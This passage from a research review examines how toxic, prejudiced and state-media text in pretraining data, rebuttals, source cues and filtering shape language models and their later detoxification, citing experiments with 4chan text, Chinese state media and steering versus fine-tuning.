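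Changing the training signal instead of the text preserves the order of a real conversation. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) kept toxic sentences from Reddit in the training text but did not train the model to predict them. Like Coalson and colleagues' token penalty, this approach would let a model learn the denial in "G are lazy? That's false" without learning to make the claim.

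The researchers applied this to the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 1B, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. The model became better at recognising toxic comments than one trained on the same documents in the usual way, and it generated much less toxic text. Training only on the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition, so the toxic context seems to have been necessary. The study did not measure whether the model rejected prejudiced claims. Its classifier also processed each sentence separately, so the training signal may have excluded rebuttals that quote a slur along with the attacks.

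## Whether the source of a text changes what a model learns from it

Researchers wrote the labels and warnings in the previous section, but ordinary text also carries clues to its source, such as its language, spelling, style and web address. In small experiments, models trained on two conflicting versions of a fact tended to favour the version from the more dependable source, even when both were equally common. The best-documented real-world case is Chinese state media. Commercial models answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English, but this may be only because so much of the Chinese text on the subject comes from state media.

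### State media in Chinese training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, ran six studies on whether governments that control the media also influence language models. Only one of them changed what a model trained on:

| Study | Main result | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Search of an open corpus | 1.64% of Chinese documents matched state media | State text is available for training |
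| Phrase completion by commercial models | Models completed 3–10% of distinctive state media phrases | Developers probably trained on such text |
| Further pretraining of an open model | Answers more favourable to the government in nearly 80% of comparisons | Adding the text caused the change |
| Researchers' questions in Chinese and English | Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of human ratings about China | The language of the question changes the answer |
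| Real users' questions in Chinese and English | Chinese answer more favourable in about 68% and 75% of cases for two models | The language of the question changes the answer |
| Comparison of 37 countries | Local-language answers more favourable where the press is less free | A correlation |

The corpus was CulturaX, an open multilingual collection with 189.5 million Chinese documents. The researchers compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in two sets of official text: news articles scripted by the state, and articles from the Communist Party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo. A document counted as a match if its similarity to either set was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, there were 3.1 million matches, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese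 Wikipedia. Documents that named political leaders or institutions matched much more often. The highest rate was 24%, for documents that mentioned the plenums of the party's central committee.

Like a toxicity filter, matching by wording can confuse mention with use, since an article that quotes an official editorial at length to criticise it could also count as a match. But it also catches official text on unofficial sites. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) instead identified state media by web address, and found that state outlets supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual counterpart to FineWeb. The two studies used different corpora and definitions of state media, but republishing probably explains some of the gap between their results. If so, blocking official sites would leave much of the official wording in the corpus.

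### Adding state media to a model's training

To test causation, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model Meta released in 2023. They trained separate versions on state-scripted news, other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text from CulturaX, then compared each version's answers about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics with those of a baseline model that had only instruction tuning. When asked in Chinese, the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

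Other state news had a smaller effect, and general web text had the smallest. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that even the general text made answers more favourable than the baseline's. A pro-government lean in ordinary Chinese web text would explain this, although a change in the model's command of Chinese could also have contributed.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the research team in Good Authority, gives an example. Before the extra training, the model answered a question in Chinese by calling China an autocratic country with power concentrated in the central government. Afterwards it denied this and called China a democracy. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so most of the changes may have been smaller than this one.

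The team also cautions that recently added documents influence models more easily. Tice and colleagues found the same with their documents about AI, which had the strongest effects when they came last. The same 6,400 articles might have very little effect if they were scattered through a full pretraining run.

The experiment changed both the source of the text and its content. Scripted news presumably praises the government more consistently than other news, so a model that ignored sources could still have changed the most after training on it. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would have to present the same articles as coming from a state newspaper in one run and from a private blog in another. None of the three training sets consisted of criticism of the government, so the study can't show how well rebuttals would have worked.

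The effect spread to other languages. It was largest in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese used on the mainland. It was weaker for questions in English than in Chinese.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models trained on similar text, they should also be more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English. To test this, nine annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages, without knowing which language each answer came from. For questions about China, they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the research, reports that the figure for other questions was 52.8%, which was no different from chance. The model is therefore unlikely to be simply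 more positive about everything in Chinese.

The researchers also took 822 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT in Chinese and translated them into English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's government than the English one in nearly 75% of cases for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% for GPT-4o. Language models judged these answers, and GPT-4o judged its own, so the human ratings are stronger evidence.

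These audits change the question without changing the training data. They show that the language of a question affects the answer, but training text is only one possible reason. Post-training could also differ between languages, for instance if the people who rated example answers in Chinese had different views from those who rated answers in English.

*Cross-National Audit* compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, which makes it easier to link a language to one government's media. The researchers asked each model about 135 questions per country, in both English and the local language. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was more favourable to those in power than its English one 75% of the time in countries with the tightest media control, and 54% of the time in countries with a free press. The researchers found the same pattern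 when they repeated the audit with newer models, including GPT-5.5.

Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much web text exists in their languages and how well models write in those languages. A model with poor Turkmen might give vague answers that a judge scores as mild approval. Refusals also complicate the newer results, because the reruns leave out any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

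A better test might use the share of state media in each language's training data. Li, Haider and colleagues found that state outlets supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. They also supply 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages and 6.8% of the Māori ones, but these outlets are all editorially independent public broadcasters. If the effect depends on government control of the media, models should favour the government in Turkmen or Belarusian but not in Nynorsk or Māori. The analysis would also need to separate one government's media from another's, because the dataset labels both China's Xinhua and the US agency that runs Radio Free Asia as state-controlled.

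### Rebuttals in another language

Language is probably the clearest clue to source that a prompt can contain. In the mixture over sources described earlier, a question in Chinese shifts nearly all the weight to sources that write in Chinese. If people attack a group mostly in one language and defend it mostly in another, a model could repeat the attacks in the first language no matter how many rebuttals it was trained on in the second.

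Suppose that the 600 attacks and 400 rebuttals about G appear in two languages. Language A has 500 attacks and 50 rebuttals, while language B has 100 attacks and 350 rebuttals. To allow for some spillover, let a document in B count as a fraction $w$ of a document in A when the model answers a question in A. Its rate of endorsement is then

$$\frac{a_A + w\,a_B}{n_A + w\,n_B}$$

where $a$ is the number of attacks in each language and $n$ is the number of attacks and rebuttals together. The table shows how much 400 new rebuttals would lower endorsement in language A:

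| Weight of text in B | No new rebuttals | 400 added in B | 400 added in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 43% | 43% |

A weight of 1 gives the balance prediction, and a weight of 0 gives the strictest form of the context prediction. The spillover Waight and colleagues found suggests the true weight is above 0 and varies with how similar the languages are. We can't determine its size from their results, because the researchers counted how often answers became more favourable, not how much each answer's probability changed.

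Findings about praise for a government may not apply to prejudice against a group, partly because an organised press office produces more uniform text than thousands of bigots do. Still, stereotypes show some sign of the same separation by language, since many of the harmful links that Le Jeune and colleagues found in models' stories appeared in only one or two languages.

Filtering can widen the gap between languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe removing Russian propaganda from the training data of a model for 34 European languages. They blocked known propaganda sites, then sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. Deleting whole topics would also remove text by Russian speakers who defend gay people or criticise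 the war. The model's answers to Russian questions about these subjects may therefore depend heavily on what it learned in other languages.

Publishers also affect which sources remain in a corpus, so it can lose one side of an argument even if no developer filters it out. In English web crawls, the share of state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, according to Li, Haider and colleagues. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, as many independent public broadcasters began blocking crawlers and controlled outlets mostly did not. Independent and controlled state media together made up only 0.19% of English pages by 2025, so the overall effect on English-language models may be small.

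### Sources that disagree about the same fact

To test whether a text's source affects what a model learns, separately from how often the text appears, researchers have to make the conflicting versions equally common. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) did this with two invented sources. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on statements that a made-up name, such as "xyz", stood for a famous person, such as Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings that served as the sources' names.

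The training data also contained questions and answers about the made-up names. The answers always agreed with statements from one source, so "xyz" would turn out to have been a queen, but never with statements from the other. The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without questions and answers that could reveal which were true. When they asked about the new names, the model answered as if the statements were true more often when they came from the previously reliable source. The difference was small but held across 20 random seeds.

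A source's record could outweigh the evidence about a particular statement. In one variation, the good source was right 95% of the time and the bad source 5% of the time. When asked directly whom a name stood for, the model was more likely to repeat the good source's false statements than the bad source's true ones. When each source was right half the time, the model treated them alike.

However, the model still learned something from the unreliable source, even though this slightly hurt its answers. On one test it also learned statements from a new source better than those from the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain. These are toy data, and a forum known for attacks on G is much harder to recognise than a fixed string at the start of a sentence.

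In a 2024 study that found a preference for formal text, Li and colleagues used a more realistic cue. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birthplaces and employers. For example, one set appeared in five short newspaper-style biographies and the other in five novel-style biographies. After fine-tuning on both, LLaMA2-7B gave the newspaper version the higher probability 63.9% of the time. It favored newspaper style over social media posts 60.7% of the time, and correct spelling over poor spelling 59.5% of the time. The preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger models.

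The style of the test sentence made little difference. The model still favored the newspaper version over the novel version 64.8% of the time when the researchers wrote the test sentences like a novel. This counts against the simplest prediction about context, that a prompt in the style of one source brings out that source's version. By analogy, rebuttals in newspapers might have some effect on how a model responds to forum-style prompts. But the model had just trained on equal numbers of the two versions, and the facts were neutral details that no community had a stake in. Attacks on a group may be more strongly associated with the places where people make them.

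The position of the source cue also seems to matter. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect only when the famous person's name came last in the statement, after the source string. Li and colleagues put invented newspaper names before or after each biography, and the model's internal representations separated reliable newspapers from unreliable ones only when the names came first. As with denials, a source's name at the bottom of an article can't change how a next-token model predicts the text above it. Language and style don't have this limitation, because they are usually apparent from the first few words.

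### Training with web addresses

Developers could make sources easier to recognise by including the address of the website each document came from. Unlike the toxicity labels described earlier, an address doesn't include a rating of the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes an experiment that put the site's address before each document for the first 90% of pretraining and removed it for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on standard tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

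Replacing each address with a random string worked equally well. The addresses apparently helped by showing which documents belonged together, not through their meaning. Using only the ending of each address, such as "org", worked less well.

Users could also steer the model by putting a site's address before the prompt. The model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when they followed the address of a trivia site, compared with 53.6% when they followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. With Wikipedia's address first, its output was several times less toxic than that of an ordinary model given no address. Wikipedia's address also made the ordinary model less toxic, but by a smaller amount, so models learn something about well-known sites even without this training.

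This suggests that a developer could keep both prejudiced attacks and the replies to them in the training data, then direct the model towards sources where the replies dominate. But the researchers measured toxicity, not stance, and the same method would also let a user ask for text like the forum's.

### Is a favoured source only a common one?

Most of these findings are compatible with the view that balance is what matters. On this view, Chinese-language models favour the government because most Chinese text about it does, and censorship removes much of the criticism. The source then matters only because it makes the corpus lopsided. The work of Waight and colleagues doesn't rule this out. The match rate for documents about party plenums is 24%, well short of a majority, but documents that don't match may still repeat the official line in other words.

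Li and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They suspected that models prefer newspapers because newspapers tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported either the newspaper version or the novel version for some of the invented people. With equal support for the two, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine times as many documents supported the novel version as the newspaper version, the model came to prefer novels. Results were similar with invented newspaper names. The model showed no preference when support was equal, and its preference grew as support became more uneven.

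But the researchers measured these preferences on different people, for whom both versions were equally common and had no other support, so counting documents about them would predict no preference. The model instead applied what it had learned about each source from documents about other people. This is still a kind of balance, but it depends on how often a source agrees with other text across many subjects, not on how many documents support or oppose a particular claim.

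A newspaper that is accurate about elections and football results would agree with most of the corpus, so a model might give extra weight to whatever it printed about G, including a polite stereotype. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out this weakness of overall source ratings, since a source's credibility depends on the claim. The same mechanism would give a rebuttal more weight in a respected newspaper than in a forum post full of spelling mistakes.

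More recent evidence suggests that repetition can overcome a preference for credible sources, at least when the conflicting texts are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or organisation, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when the prompt contained a social media user's table twice and a government source's table once, every model switched to favouring the social media user's.

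The number of people behind a claim mattered much less than the number of copies. Repeating the table under the same user's name shifted the models' preference by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 34 points when the repeat appeared under a second user's name. Listing both users above a single copy shifted the preference by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government source.

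These numbers come from models reading two tables in a prompt, so they don't transfer directly to training on thousands of documents. If training works similarly, though, repetition would favour attacks, because their wording varies less than that of replies. A slogan about G that people copy word for word could outweigh a more credible rebuttal that appears once. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model by training it further and instructing it to consider credibility, so the effect isn't a fixed property of language models.

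## Whether toxic training data helps or hurts later detoxification

Toxic text in pretraining makes a base model more toxic, but it may also make the toxicity easier to remove later. In the main experiment on this question, models that took 10% of their training text from the forum 4chan were much less toxic after steering than models trained only on clean text. The models were small, though, and the advantage nearly vanished with supervised fine-tuning. The result is a reason to keep some prejudiced text in a corpus, but it doesn't show that counter-speech offsets that text, because the researchers added toxic text without deliberately adding replies to it.

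### Filtered models recognise less hate speech

Much of the dispute goes back to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), for which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. To test toxicity filters, they removed documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 to 0.3. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4. Models trained on heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity.

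The recognition tests used three datasets covering hate speech, stereotypes and general offensiveness, so this part of the result is fairly relevant to prejudice. The researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing it, but this evidently didn't make up for what the filter had removed from the pretraining data.

An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of C4, produced the best recognition on every dataset. It also raised average performance on question answering by 1.7%, while the strictest toxicity filter lowered it by 2.7%. Part of that loss may come from having less text to train on. Each model was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

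Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritise toxicity recognition during pretraining, since instruction tuning and similar methods can curb toxic output later. They did not test whether those methods work better on a model that recognises toxicity well. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from that question in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

### Entanglement

Many researchers think that a model represents a concept such as toxicity as a direction in its internal activations. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

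$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another.

Steering pushes the activations along a chosen direction, which also moves them along any direction that overlaps with it. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also pushes them 8 units away from informality. The more a concept's direction overlaps with others, the more steering against it damages the model's other abilities.

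To find out how training data affects entanglement, the researchers trained tiny models with four-dimensional internal states. The data came from three random processes that produced sequences of the same four symbols, so each model had twelve features to represent. With twelve feature directions in four dimensions, at least one must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. One process supplied less data than the other two. As its share grew, the entanglement of its features fell sharply toward the other features' average of about 0.8.

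If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on very little toxic text would represent it poorly, and adding more would help. But in the toy experiment, the extra data only brought the rare features down to the level of the others, which suggests that the benefit levels off once toxicity is about as common as other concepts.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides independent support for a link with frequency. It found that models were more likely to represent a factual relation, such as the one between France and Paris, in a simple linear form when the relation's terms often occurred together in the pretraining text. This is a correlation, and it concerns facts rather than attitudes.

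### Adding 4chan to clean text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added 4chan text until it made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus. The corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the researchers trained each version twice with different random seeds. The 4chan text came from /pol/, a board that *Generative Data Refinement* describes as notorious for racist and sexist posts.

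General ability hardly changed; average scores on eight standard tests stayed between 0.51 and 0.52. The models became steadily better at identifying toxic statements as the share of 4chan text rose, which agrees with the earlier filtering study.

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activations. They trained one for each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, using 8,960 labelled statements from ToxiGen. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference was small, but the 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate. These heads matter most for steering because it changed only 30 heads.

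A probe can detect toxicity accurately even if the direction it uses overlaps with other directions, so probe accuracy does not measure entanglement. The toy experiment therefore may not explain what happened in the larger models.

Finally, the researchers detoxified the models and had Perspective API score their continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the loss is on ordinary web text. Lower numbers are better throughout:

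| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
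| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Before detoxification, the model with 4chan text in its training data was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts. After every detoxification method, it was less toxic than the clean model treated the same way. Weak steering cut its ToxiGen score by two-thirds and the clean model's by an eighth. Both models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

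Weak steering of the 4chan model also did better than MEDA and INST, the two labelling methods from Prabhumoye and colleagues. MEDA scored 22.02 on ToxiGen and 28.32 on RealToxicityPrompts, while INST scored 18.99 and 30.09. Their losses, 2.71 for MEDA and 2.73 for INST, were slightly higher than the weakly steered model's.

### The cost of strong steering

Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 2.63 but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. That is an 84% increase in perplexity, enough to make its text noticeably worse. The same setting raised the clean model's perplexity by only 32%. The 4chan model's lower entanglement should have made it less prone to this damage, although the same setting may not have moved both models' activations equally far.

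Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still does far better. It scores 8.19 with medium steering at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scores 19.82 with strong steering at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same two settings give 14.28 and 13.33, so the advantage disappears. The benefit of toxic pretraining therefore depends on the prompts and on how strongly the developer steers the model.

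Another reason for caution about steering is that it performed poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning on a benchmark cited in *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026). If developers mostly use prompting and fine-tuning, the results for those methods matter more than the dramatic numbers for steering.

### Fine-tuning gives mixed results

SFT lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score by 12 points and the clean model's by only 2. In that sense, the toxicity was easier to remove. But the 4chan model had started 8 points higher, so it ended less than 2 points below the clean model. A developer using only SFT would gain very little by adding toxic text.

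The DPO results give much stronger support to the idea that toxic training data helps later detoxification. The 4chan model ended 11 points lower on ToxiGen and nearly 17 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts, with almost no extra loss. DPO may make better use of what a model has already learned about toxic text because it includes rejected answers, but the study did not test this explanation.

Adding toxic text helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% toxic text and rose at higher shares, but stayed below the clean model's level. With SFT and DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% and higher again at 20%. One possible explanation is that each addition makes the base model more toxic, while the gain in how easily the toxicity can be removed levels off, as it did in the toy experiment. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment and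 describe 25% as deliberately exaggerated.

The smallest amount of 4chan text the experiment tested, other than none, was 5% of the training data. By Mendu and colleagues' count, only 0.2–0.3% of web pages promote hate or violence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer should filter out the much smaller amount of such text that web corpora normally contain.

### Toxicity, or just 4chan?

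All of the added text came from 4chan, which has a distinctive style, so a model trained on it together with C4 could become good at telling the two sources apart. Steering the model away from toxicity might then largely mean steering it away from writing like a 4chan user. This would fit the context prediction, and it would leave polite prejudice from books and news articles in place.

The toxicity scores can't rule this out. The ToxiGen prompts concern minority groups, but Perspective API could still give low scores to continuations that express stereotypes politely. To separate the effect of toxicity from that of 4chan's style, researchers would need to add prejudiced text from several sources, including polite ones, and test the models on a source left out of training.

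In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained new probes on labelled online comments, then listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 25% 4chan text. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list includes "Gay".

Group names may appear because people often insult those groups in the model's corpus or in the labelled comments. Either way, steering a model away from such a direction could make it less likely to mention Jews, even to defend them. The study did not check whether the steered models could still write counter-speech.

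### The case for keeping toxic text out

The most practical objection is that detoxification can be undone. Anyone running an open model can leave out the steering and be left with the more toxic of the two base models. Post-training is more durable than steering, but further training can weaken it. In Yahia and colleagues' models, stereotyped associations also persisted through ordinary post-training.

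Maini and colleagues generalise from this, arguing that post-training suppresses what a model learned in pretraining without removing it. Li and colleagues accept much the same premise but draw the opposite conclusion. They suggest that if later training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, it may be better to strengthen that knowledge so that the model can recognise toxic text.

Maini and colleagues' results favour replacing harmful text over deleting it. Immediately after pretraining, the model trained on ordinary web text complied with 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the model trained with rewritten pages, refusals and the other additions. A developer who can get a safer base model this way has less reason to add raw attacks to the training data and hope to remove their effects later.

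Rewriting can also reduce toxicity in the narrower sense. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method for finding and rewriting toxic passages in a corpus while keeping most of their meaning. The method lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.18. *Generative Data Refinement* used a similar method on pairs of posts from the same 4chan board, and the rewritten posts scored as less toxic than conversations the rewriting model made up from scratch. Neither result shows whether a model trained on the rewritten text would respond as well to DPO or steering as one trained on the originals.

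### Can a model learn to avoid what it has never read?

The strongest evidence against the need for exposure comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to stop models from learning medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One method removed whole documents about medicine, while another replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder.

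They then fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. So a model with almost no knowledge of a subject can be easier to control. But removing whole documents worked badly, because that model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

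Rathi and Radford don't think this contradicts the research on toxicity. A model can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting words that were rare in its training data, whereas toxic remarks consist mostly of familiar words. In support of this, their filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease.

Most prejudice, like toxicity, is expressed in ordinary words. A model that never trained on "G are lazy" would still have encountered "G" and "lazy" in other text, so it could not detect the stereotype from unfamiliar words. Slurs are more like medical terms, so filtering them token by token might work better. But developers usually filter hateful text by the document, the method that made refusal training harder.

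Models can also infer what a filter removed. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained small models on invented medical facts. When they removed only the statements they defined as harmful, the models could still work out some of that information from the harmless ones. Removing everything related to harmful outcomes largely prevented this, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. Stereotypes could pose the same problem, because a model can pick them up from obituaries and novels as well as from attacks on a group. A filter strict enough to remove every such source would also remove much ordinary writing about people.

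### Newer results

No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment with larger models or with a measure of prejudice. The closest is by Sam and colleagues, whose model trained only on safe pages was the least safe immediately after pretraining. They see this as consistent with the case for exposing models to harmful text. But their safer models were trained on rewritten pages and refusals, not on the raw harmful text, so the result doesn't show that a corpus has to contain attacks.

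Tice and colleagues found a similar pattern when they spread documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining. After post-training, the model behaved better than the baseline. They consider their findings consistent with the research on toxicity, but add that developers may still need to filter out especially harmful examples.

Larger models may not need extra toxic text to form a usable direction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that directions for traits such as "evil" appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and could still steer the model after post-training. The directions kept changing throughout pretraining, so more data may have improved them. The finding also may not extend to prejudice against a particular group, because "evil" is a much broader idea and plenty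 of fiction describes it.

Other methods improve control without adding attacks to the corpus:

- *CausalDetox* (2026) fine-tuned selected attention heads in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to separate toxicity from other concepts. This lowered its ToxiGen score from 0.25 to 0.22, and adding steering lowered it to 0.17.
- Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, repeatedly adjusted the numbers that represent a prompt until the continuation became less toxic. This worked on several existing models, but every answer required extra generation.
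- Castillo and colleagues pretrained a model with a separate input for describing the features of the text it should write. They could steer it more strongly than comparable open models.

None of these studies compared its method with toxic pretraining on the same model. But they show other ways to make a model easier to steer besides exposing it to more attacks, which weakens the argument for accepting a more toxic base model.

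### What replies might add

The 4chan experiment supports the third meaning of "neutralise", in which prejudice remains after pretraining but becomes easier to remove. It doesn't support the idea that counter-speech cancels prejudiced text, because the base model became more toxic and the researchers never varied the amount of counter-speech. The training data probably contained some counter-speech, since people argue with one another in 4chan threads and C4 includes articles that criticise racism, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the prejudiced text.

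Rebuttals could still affect what a model learns to recognise. Suppose "G" and "lazy" appear together only in attacks. A direction in the model's activations that responds to the two words appearing together would identify the attacks just as well as one that responds to contempt for G. Steering against it might suppress "It's a myth that G are lazy" along with the stereotype. If the corpus also contained rebuttals that quote the claim, the model would be more likely to learn the difference between asserting the claim and quoting it, because different text tends to follow each. Rebuttals might therefore make detoxification more precise even if they left the base model just as prejudiced.

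The closest evidence comes from the second part of the study by Li, Tang and colleagues. They divided pretraining documents into short segments and inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each one, where a reply would normally come. After post-training in the same format, models with 1.7 billion parameters were better at classifying unsafe text and much less likely to produce it. In the invented medical world, adding verdicts to the filtered text kept accuracy on ordinary questions at 75.00% and prevented most of the unsafe behaviour that remained after filtering alone.

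Comments placed after a text can therefore make a model's output easier to control later, at least when a classifier writes them in a fixed format and attaches one to every segment. The model also learned to write safety assessments of its own output and to stop when it had labeled that output unsafe, which it would be unlikely to learn from forum arguments.
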